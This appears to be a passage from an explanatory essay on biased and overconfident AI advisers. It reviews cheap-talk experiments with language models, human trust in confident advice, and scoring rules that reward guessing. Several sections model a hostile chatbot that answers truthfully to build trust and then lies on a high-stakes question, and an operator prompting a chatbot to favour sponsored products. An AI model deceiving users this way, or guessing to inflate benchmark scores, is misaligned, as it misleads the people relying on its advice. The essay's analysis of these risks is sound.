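Minozzi and Woon treat the difference between typing and using the slider as evidence for limited reasoning, since a dislike of lying should not depend on the medium. That inference is shaky, because typing a false sentence may well feel worse than moving a slider too far.

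### Eight language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the adviser's role. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state, the bias and the adviser's objective, and asked it for one short message to the advisee. They used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. They originally planned to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 replies in total.

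A statistical program called a decoder processed the messages in place of a human advisee. It learned from a sample which states the messages usually went with, then estimated the state behind each new message.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 equal slices and measured how much a message revealed about which slice contained the state. Their measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the slice and 1 if it always identifies it. Identifying one slice among 20 takes the equivalent of 4.3 yes-or-no questions. At a bias of 0.12, the equilibrium message reveals only whether the state is above or below 0.26. Because the state is usually above 0.26, the message is worth less than a full question, about 0.8, which gives a score of 0.18.

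| Bias *b* | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.)

Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but they still revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. They generally reported the true figure plus the bias, so an advisee who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true figure. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

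One version of the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff, and another stressed accuracy and honesty. The choice between them made a negligible difference.

The models did not hurt themselves by being as honest as they were, because the decoder learned to subtract the bias and left the adviser no worse off than if it had told the truth. At a bias of 0.12, sending the equilibrium intervals to the same decoder would have more than tripled the adviser's loss. Vague messages are an equilibrium strategy only if the advisee also plays her equilibrium strategy, whereas the decoder adapted to whatever the models sent. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vague messages served them better.

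An adviser trained on the game itself might behave differently. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both players learned through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. In those simulations too, messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. A sender trained this way keeps using whatever has worked on the receiver. The eight chatbots could not learn this way because each message was a one-off and they never saw the result.

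### What the models could do with a hint

In a further test, the researchers told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are. At a bias of 0.12, for instance, a correct message was that the state lay between 0.26 and 1. The reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. Following the hint raised the advising model's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

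This could mean that the reasoning models can work out the strategy but don't use it unprompted, or that they remember a textbook formula and put the hint's number into it. To find out, the researchers gave the models a false hint, with two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated one of the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5, which had given correct intervals in 65% to 80% of messages after the true hint, mostly followed the false one. This is some evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the number it was given, but little evidence about the other models.

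A fault in the decoder almost reversed the results with hints. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the states, which worked well when the messages were bare numbers. After the hint, however, some messages gave a label such as "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, and the decoder read these as 7 and 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages gave the exact equilibrium intervals, but the decoder detected only two distinct levels and produced a score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each format separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

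The software gave no warning of the problem. The researchers found it by checking the raw messages, and they now recommend this check for any benchmark that relies on a fitted decoder. They also tried a decoder that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. It couldn't recover the value of a written number, so it scored messages that revealed almost everything as near-babbling.

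This kind of score therefore depends on the reader as well as the message. The 0.82 at a bias of 0.12 describes what a reader can learn after studying many of a model's messages alongside the true answers, but the saver sees only one message, without the true answer.

### Subtracting a bias one has to guess

Suppose the right share is 40% and one of these models, with a bias of 0.12, tells the saver "52%". If she follows this advice exactly, she invests £1,200 too much. If she guesses that the bias is 0.05 and subtracts 5 points, she invests £700 too much. If an unbiased chatbot tells her "40%" and she subtracts 12 points, she invests £1,200 too little.

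Even so, she would do better by believing one of these models outright than she does by listening carefully in the equilibrium, for the same reason that she would do better by handing over the decision. Once the bias exceeds about 0.29, however, she would do better to ignore the advice and invest half her money.

She also couldn't count on the slant staying the same. If enough customers began to subtract it, the operator would have a reason to specify a larger bias in the prompt, which would be easy because the models tend to add whatever bias they are given.

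A real operator is unlikely to give its chatbot a bias as a number. It is more likely to ask the chatbot to favour certain products, and the reply will be something like "the second is certainly better", which contains no figure for the user to correct. The Pittsburgh experiment shows that people still over-communicate when they can write freely, but the typed messages there were mostly about one number on a known scale. The adviser in these games also always prefers a somewhat higher choice, not the highest possible one, so its preferred choice still depends on the truth. An adviser on a fixed commission may prefer the same choice whatever the truth is.

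These experiments also don't show how people respond to a biased AI adviser. Cai and Wang had people advise people, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues had models advise a program. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) had no human players either. Pairs of models exchanged messages before each round of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the messages made them switch less often between moves. Both models had the same information about the game, so neither was advising the other. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study did talk to chatbots that argued for wrong answers, but about reasoning questions, where the chatbots had no fixed bias that participants could correct for.

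People may well not subtract the right amount from a chatbot's advice. The UCLA students knew the exact gap between their interests and the adviser's, and saw the true answer after every round. When the gap was 4, they still did worse than if they had ignored the advice.

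## Confidence, feedback and track record in a weight-guessing experiment

People who can't tell how far a chatbot's interests differ from their own may still be able to check how often its confident claims are right. Psychologists have two rival hypotheses about how people respond to such checks. Price and Stone (2004) proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, believing the more confident adviser even when past results give them reason for doubt. According to the calibration hypothesis, proposed by Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008), people presume that confidence is justified only until they see results. After that, a confident mistake damages an adviser's credibility more than a hesitant one does.

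Sah and colleagues describe experiments that supported each team's view. Price and Stone showed people two advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise or fall. The two always predicted the same direction and were right in 18 of 24 cases, but one stated a confidence 15 percentage points higher. Participants preferred the more confident adviser, although the other was better calibrated. They may not have been careless, because the more confident adviser's percentage was closer to the outcome in 18 cases and further from it in only six. Anyone who judged the forecasts one at a time would have thought that adviser was better.

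Tenney and colleagues gave people fictional eyewitness testimony instead. Errors badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses but did much less harm to hesitant ones. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because mistakes were easier to notice in the court cases than in the stock forecasts. So they designed a task that let them control how much people learned about the adviser's accuracy.

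### Guessing weights from photographs

In the first study, 184 people, most of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, spreading their guesses over 14 ten-pound bands. They then received one line of advice, for example that the adviser was 65% confident that the person weighed between 90 and 99 pounds, and could revise their answer. They had good reason to listen, because the researchers had told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Accurate answers earned lottery tickets for $100 prizes.

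The fictional adviser came in four versions, each either confident or modest and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers claimed to be 85% to 100% sure, and modest ones 25% to 35%. On the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always named the right weight band, while the inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs. On the other five, the advice came without a percentage and participants did not see the true weight. Participants then rated the adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score.

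A second study used five photographs and 377 people, of whom 120 got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The table shows the credibility scores from both studies when feedback was free. The third column is calculated from the average stated confidence, which was 95% or 30%.

| Adviser | Results on five photographs | Chance of such results if the stated confidence were right | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study |
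|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | All right | 77% | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Modest and accurate | All right | 1 in 400 | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Modest and inaccurate | All wrong | 17% | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and inaccurate | All wrong | 1 in 3 million | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest scores in both studies, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But participants did not penalize every mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They rated a badly underconfident adviser, who claimed 30% confidence but was right five times in a row, far above a modest adviser whose errors matched its low stated confidence. In the second study, the underconfident adviser scored about as well as the confident one with the same perfect record.

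These scores would give an adviser some reason to be honest about its doubts. If it expected to be either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five, sounding confident would raise its average score only if its chance of being right was above about 65% in the first study, or 81% in the second.

Confidence had no reliable effect on how far people moved their estimates once they could see the results. The weight of advice averaged 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones in the first study, and 0.82 and 0.53 in the second. Inaccurate advisers still moved people about halfway, even though they were always wrong, because they had supposedly seen a better picture and their errors went in both directions, so people could not correct for a constant bias. The formula also counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it, which may have raised the figure for advisers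 whom people had learned to distrust.

### When feedback is missing or costs something

In the second study, 131 participants never found out whether their adviser was right, so the adviser's accuracy did not affect how far they followed the advice. They moved their guesses much further towards those of confident advisers, with a weight of advice of 0.93 compared with 0.60 for modest ones.

People usually give advice much less weight than 0.93, but that weight was reasonable if the adviser was 95% likely to be right, and nothing in the task suggested otherwise. However, an adviser with no knowledge could have had the same influence by stating the same confidence.

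Participants were more cautious in rating advisers than in following their advice. They rated a confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, so they seemed to hold back some trust until they had seen proof. Yet their weight of advice was about the same, at 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. Asking people whether they trust a chatbot could therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much they would follow it.

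The remaining 126 participants could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with a modest one. Confidence also had more influence when feedback cost a ticket. The weight of advice was 0.77 for confident advisers and 0.54 for modest ones, while accuracy had no reliable effect.

The gap between confident and modest advisers was even wider among people who never bought feedback (0.83 versus 0.42), but it disappeared among those who bought it (0.67 versus 0.68). This doesn't prove that buying feedback stopped people from following confidence, because participants chose whether to buy it, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

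It wasn't foolish to buy little feedback. It cost a ticket when a photograph could earn at most two, and it arrived only after the final answer, so it could help only with later photographs. But if participants had any doubt about the adviser's honesty, they were wrong to skip feedback more often when the adviser was confident. Suppose half of the advisers who claim 95% confidence are right 95% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time. A single error then cuts the chance that an adviser is one of the good ones from 50% to 7%. One error reveals little about an adviser who claims 30% confidence, because even an honest one would be wrong 70% of the time.

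So an adviser's confidence can make people less likely to check whether that confidence is justified. Sah and colleagues recommend that people look for information about advisers' accuracy and reward advisers for being accurate. But they tested only written advice and did not vary whether the adviser was paid for accuracy or for something else. An adviser with a conflict of interest might deliberately build up a good record.

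### A good record from a hostile adviser

In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a person must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she does not know. The adviser benefits from building a reputation through reliable behaviour, and sometimes from exploiting that reputation later.

Suppose the saver asks a chatbot 20 small questions, each with two equally likely answers. She gains £10 for acting on the right answer and loses £10 for acting on the wrong one. She then asks a question with £10,000 at stake. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot is friendly, in which case it always tells the truth. Otherwise it is hostile, knows the answers and gains whatever she loses. She learns the right answer after each question and ignores the chatbot for good once she catches it lying.

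A hostile chatbot that lied on the first question would gain £10 and nothing more. Answering the 20 small questions truthfully costs it £200, but it can then gain £10,000 with one lie. It therefore behaves like a friendly chatbot until the last question. Since both types have perfect records by then, the saver should still put the chance that hers is friendly at 60%. If she wrongly assumed that a hostile chatbot would get half of the small questions wrong, 20 correct answers would leave her almost certain that hers was friendly.

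She should still follow the advice on the large question, because a 60% chance of a truthful answer is better than a coin toss. She would have been equally willing to follow it without the 20 correct answers.

An adviser's record can reveal something about its motive if some hostile advisers have already exposed themselves by lying. Suppose there is just one small question and the saver starts only 40% sure that the chatbot is friendly. If a hostile chatbot always answered the small question truthfully, she would still be too suspicious to follow its advice on the large one. In equilibrium, a hostile chatbot lies on the small question a third of the time, so a correct answer raises her trust from 40% to 50%, just enough to make her indifferent between following and ignoring the advice on the large question.

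A chatbot's record on decisions as large as the present one is better evidence about its motive than a longer record on trivial ones. If a user starts out 60% sure that a chatbot is friendly and there are only two questions, a hostile chatbot gains by telling the truth on the first only if the second is worth more than twice as much. With equal stakes it would lie on the first, so a truthful first answer would show that the chatbot was friendly.

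Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of this kind, the adviser usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. The operator of a commercial chatbot may give up even less to build trust than the hostile adviser does. The operator loses nothing when the chatbot correctly answers questions about recipes or train times, and gains only when it occasionally recommends a sponsored product.

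The saver in this example could be sure of catching a lie, but in practice honest advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* concluded that this lets a dishonest adviser with inside information mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Say an honest adviser is right 80% of the time and a dishonest one 60%. A saver who begins 60% sure that her adviser is honest, and then sees it get six out of ten answers right, should still give it about a one-in-three chance of being honest, even though six out of ten is the score she would expect from a dishonest one.

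Getting good advice now can make it harder to learn whom to trust. In the model in *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2019), advisers who care enough about seeming both skilled and unbiased may all tell the truth. The decision-maker then learns how able they are but nothing about their bias. If some advisers misreport mainly because of a conflict of interest, her current decision suffers, but she may choose better advisers later.

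### Why honest advisers may hold back

An honest adviser who fears looking biased may also give bad advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows how this happens when the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. One of his examples is a financial adviser whose client suspects the adviser may be trying to offload unwanted stock.

Suppose that the saver's chatbot has evidence about which of the two products is better, and that this evidence is right 80% of the time. There is a 50% chance that the chatbot is honest and recommends the product its evidence favors. Otherwise, it is biased toward the second product and always recommends it. If the chatbot recommends the second product and that turns out to be right, the probability that it is honest falls from 50% to 44%. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, the probability falls to 17%. If the chatbot recommends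 the first product, it must be honest, however the products perform.

Being right therefore reduces the damage to the chatbot's reputation but does not prevent it, and that damage limits how much good the chatbot can do later. The next time it recommends a suspect product, it can raise her belief that the product is better from 50% to only 60% if its reputation for honesty is 50%, but to 75% if its reputation is 90%. An honest chatbot that wants her to listen to its later advice therefore has a reason to recommend the first product now, even if its evidence favours the second.

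Once she expects this, its praise of the first product is also less informative. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about later decisions, nothing it says about the current one is informative. The Indiana students who recommended the less suspicious project had a similar motive, although they wanted the client to accept their advice immediately.

A decision-maker who keeps track of advice still benefits, because biased advisers moderate their claims to protect their reputations and because she learns something about which advisers are biased. Morris finds that either benefit may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the numbers.

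There is some laboratory evidence that advisers make sacrifices for credibility. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, set up joint ventures in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely return and often had more to gain from investment. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes did not recommend investing, even when recommending it might have made them money.

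The desire for a reputation for accuracy distorts advice in a different way. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants only to seem well informed. Because an evaluator later compares the report with what happened, the expert does better by predicting the most likely outcome than by reporting honestly. That outcome may be what everyone already expected.

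Suppose everybody thinks the first product has an 80% chance of doing better, and the expert then receives private evidence for the second. The evidence is right 70% of the time. Given both, the first product still has a 63% chance of doing better, so the expert recommends it and doesn't disclose the contrary evidence. With two products, the expert reports honestly only if the general opinion lies between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, the saver hears the same recommendation whatever the expert found.

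An expert's evidence is usually a matter of degree, and Ottaviani and Sørensen find that full honesty is almost never an equilibrium in such cases. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people expect, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) add in a companion paper that when people are already nearly sure of the answer, an adviser of this kind can't convey any information to them.

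Experts who know how good they are may be tempted to exaggerate instead. Better information leads to more extreme beliefs, so people who take an expert's stated belief at face value are likely to see an extreme one as a sign of ability. Even an adviser that earns no commission therefore has a reason to overstate its confidence.

### What makes an expert say "I don't know"

Backus and Little (2018) show in *I Don't Know* that an expert who cares only about seeming competent will still bluff by guessing if people check only whether the answer was correct.

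In their model, some questions are answerable and others are not. Competent experts know the answer to every answerable question and can tell which questions are unanswerable. Incompetent experts don't know the answers or which questions have one. Suppose, for example, that 60% of experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and one of two possible answers has a 60% chance of being right based on general knowledge alone.

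If every expert who lacked the answer admitted it, an expert who said "I don't know" would be judged 47% likely to be competent, since even good experts often face unanswerable questions. An expert who instead guessed the likelier answer would have a 60% chance of being right and being judged certain to be competent. A wrong guess would show only that the expert didn't know, so the judged likelihood would fall no lower than 47%. On average, an expert who guessed would be judged at least 79% likely to be competent.

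People could deter guessing if they took every wrong answer as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little rule this out as an empty threat. When people check only the answer, a competent expert with an unanswerable question has exactly the same incentives as an incompetent one, and the model assumes that experts in the same position behave alike. (Without that assumption, honest equilibria sometimes exist.)

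The incentives change if people also find out whether the question was answerable. An expert who gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question must have been bluffing, even if the answer was right. The table gives the average reputation each reply would earn in an honest equilibrium with the same numbers.

| What people check afterwards | Competent expert, unanswerable question: "I don't know" | The same expert guesses | Incompetent expert: "I don't know" | The same expert guesses |
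|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | 47% | At least 79% | 47% | At least 79% |
| Also whether the question was answerable | 60% | 0% | 36% | 24% |

With both checks, all experts do better to admit ignorance. If 70% of questions were answerable, incompetent experts would start guessing again because they would be less likely to get an unanswerable one, but competent experts would still have no reason to guess. Backus and Little also find that checking only whether the question was answerable can be enough if unanswerable questions are common and the expert cares at least slightly about the quality of the decision.

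They suggest that organisations have experts managed by other experts, who can judge what was knowable. A similar check could work in training chatbots if developers added questions that the available facts can't settle and penalised definite answers to them.

The saver can sometimes make this check herself, without waiting for the outcome. If the better product depends on how the stock market does over the next five years, nobody can be certain which it is, so the word "certainly" in a chatbot's answer is too strong.

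### AI advisers with known and unknown accuracy

Many users have never checked an AI system's record and rely on a general impression of its quality. To test the effect of relying on such an impression, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts from a 1950s television show in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts, guessed who was telling the truth and then saw an AI system's guess. They could keep their own answer or switch, and they earned $3 if their final answer on a randomly chosen transcript was correct.

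The guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which of its guesses to show, creating advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Only half of the participants learned the adviser's score before deciding whether to switch, and none learned which guesses were right.

| AI adviser's accuracy | Switched to its answer: accuracy hidden, disclosed | Final answers correct: hidden, disclosed | Change from people's own first guesses: hidden, disclosed |
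|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22%, 14% | 26%, 25% | −5 points, no change |
| 40% | 24%, 17% | 38%, 44% | −2 points, +2 points |
| 60% | 25%, 23% | 48%, 46% | +10 points, +10 points |

When the advisers' accuracy was hidden, participants switched to the adviser's answer about equally often with all three advisers. They typically expected the AI system to be right on three transcripts out of five, whichever adviser they had. This was correct for the best adviser but far too high for the worst, which did worse than random guessing.

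Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protected people from the worst adviser. People who saw the disclosure did switch to its answer less often, but the evidence that this helped them is weaker. Both groups ended up with about the same share of correct answers. The group without disclosure lost five points only because its first guesses had been somewhat better, and that difference could be due to chance.

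People also made too little use of the best adviser. Their own guesses on its transcripts were right about 37% of the time, although they were about 60% confident in them. Adopting all of its answers would have made them right 60% of the time, but even those who knew its score reached only 46%. They seem to have overrated themselves as well as the worse advisers. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a similar reluctance in an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), where only a minority of people used an available lie-detection algorithm, though those who did nearly always followed it.

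Results that people see for themselves may affect them more than a published score. Seeing results helped both the weight-guessing students and the participants in Jones and colleagues' study tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but those experiments differ from this one in too many ways for a direct comparison.

A published score is also less informative in real life than it was in this experiment, where it described the same five transcripts participants were working on. A saver who reads that a chatbot is right 90% of the time is seeing an average over other people's questions, most of which may have been easier than hers.

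## How sure language models sound and how sure their users become

The saver can't tell from a chatbot's average score which of its answers to doubt. A confidence level for each answer could help, and language models already produce something like one. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and these probabilities tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Users seldom see them and have to go by the wording, which is a much less informative guide to whether an answer is right.

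In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the difference with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most people had to judge the answer by how the model explained it.

The last two columns of the table compare the model's own probabilities with people's estimates. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

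| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Model's confidence favoured the right answer | People's confidence favoured the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 78% | 59% |

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so anyone who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have overrated them. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

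The researchers also instructed the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. Each step up made people more confident in the answer. People also trusted long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them judge which answers were right. Their confidence favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

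An operator could put the same kind of instruction in a system prompt. If the operator told the chatbot to sound sure about one savings product and explain why at length, the tone and the length would probably both make the saver more confident, even if the chatbot had no more evidence for that product than for the other.

A simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people would judge a language model's answers better if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it happened to match, for example when an answer with a low probability was worded with "I am not sure". In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Nobody in the study used a chatbot that always worded its answers this way, so users of one might react differently.

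Even in this subset, people's own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They knew better when to doubt the model, but they had no better answer to give instead. Across all the exam questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The saver has more options, because if the chatbot says it is unsure, she can look up the fees, ask someone else or split her money between the two products.

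### Stated confidence that is too high or too low

Some AI systems show a confidence percentage with each answer, but the percentage can be wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants chose a city, saw an AI system's suggestion and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

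| Average stated confidence | Participants who noticed that it was too low or too high | Advice adopted | Improvement in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | (it was accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point difference in stated confidence changed the rate at which people took the advice by 13 to 17 points. People who used the overconfident system accepted more wrong suggestions, and those who used the underconfident one rejected more correct ones. All three groups said they trusted the system about equally.

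The participants weren't told which suggestions had been right, so it would be unfair to call them careless. Even with that information, a gap of ten points is hard to detect. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be right 70% or 80% of the time. If she then sees it get 14 out of 20 answers right, exactly 70%, the probability that its true accuracy is 70% rises only from 50% to 64%.

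In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the results of practice questions. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem. This made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions from the overconfident system, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and overall they did no better. They lost trust in the predictions themselves, which were as accurate as before. It would have been more useful to read "80%" as 70% and keep using the predictions.

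In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied how well a single adviser's confidence matched its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw scripted advice that they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles. Its confidence was appropriate on eight puzzles, either high with a right answer or low with a wrong one. It was the reverse on seven and medium on the other five.

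Advice given with high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. Advice with those confidence levels reversed raised it by 2. This is roughly what would happen if people mostly followed the confidence label. High confidence led some people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and low confidence led others to keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one. All participants got the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap.

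Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was, from 1 to 4. Highly confident advice scored 2.48 on average and hesitant advice 1.87. Whether the confidence was appropriate made a difference of only 0.12. A company that improved its chatbot by asking users what they found helpful could easily end up making it sound more certain.

### "I think" in English and in Japanese

The same degree of hedging can mean different things in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first had GPT-4o and two smaller models answer exam questions in five languages, adding a phrase to each answer that expressed a level of confidence. The researchers then recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and the opening words of a reply, such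 as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

| Language | GPT-4o's error rate when it sounded certain | People's reliance on certain wording | The two rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |

The last column estimates how often a user would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounded certain. The estimate is rough because it combines errors on exam questions with people's reliance on geography answers.

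GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty. But each hedge may protect Japanese speakers less, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They may have been right to treat the hedges differently. If speakers of a language say "I think" out of habit, whether or not they have doubts, the phrase is weak evidence of doubt, just as "certain" is weak evidence from an adviser who always says it.

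Most chatbot answers contain no phrase expressing certainty or doubt unless the user asks for one. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on answers without one even more than on answers with phrases like "It's definitely", so a chatbot can seem sure just by not mentioning any doubt.

### What a model's hedges are worth

If the saver's chatbot does hedge, she needs to know whether the hedge reflects real uncertainty. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with short factual questions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They trained a small program on people's ratings of thousands of phrases to turn wording such as "I'm fairly sure" or "it might be" into a confidence score, then compared the scores with the accuracy of the answers.

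When the models simply answered the question, most of them hedged poorly. GPT-5's wording favoured the right answer over a wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance, and Claude Sonnet 4's did so 62% of the time. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Claude Sonnet 4's figure to 82%, but GPT-5's only to 53%. GPT-5 improved more when the researchers let it reason longer before answering. Users can add such an instruction themselves, but they can't tell from the reply whether it improves their model's hedging.

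If a model used each hedge consistently, a regular user could learn what its "probably" means, even if a person would mean something different by the word. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's real confidence in an answer by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the first. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence when it used the phrase and tested how well this average predicted its confidence the next time it did so.

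For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on questions of a different kind. So someone who had learned what "probably" meant when GPT-5 answered trivia questions could badly misread it in an answer about science. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points, partly because its phrases all went with nearly the same level of confidence. That made them easy to predict but not very useful.

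Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A user of such a model can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but not much from which hedge the model uses.

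Their measure of confidence has a weakness, since a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as confident. The developers have since released newer models, which may hedge better.

### Why training can reward sounding sure

Developers compare models on standard tests, and most of these tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this encourages models to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to earn

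*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

by answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). In most tests *L* is zero, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing pays only above 50%. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini got slightly more questions right, so it ranks higher on accuracy. Experts in Backus and Little's model bluff for a similar reason when people check only whether the experts' answers were right.

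The same problem can discourage developers from fixing wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and say "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, which would have lowered their scores on an ordinary test. When the researchers penalised wrong answers and stated the scoring rule in the question, the same change raised the scores.

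Stating the penalty wasn't enough to make the models cautious. Without the double check, all four (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was the equivalent of three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Penalties of this kind affect whether a model answers, but not how sure it sounds when it does. With a penalty of three points, a model could answer every question on which its confidence is above 75% and call every answer certain. To reward accurate wording, a test would have to score the stated confidence too. A standard method has the model state a probability and penalises the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time then averages a penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%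 and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Human raters also put pressure on models to sound sure. Rathi and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that people prefer answers that sound certain. The usefulness ratings in the logic-puzzle experiment also suggest this preference, although nobody used them to train a model.

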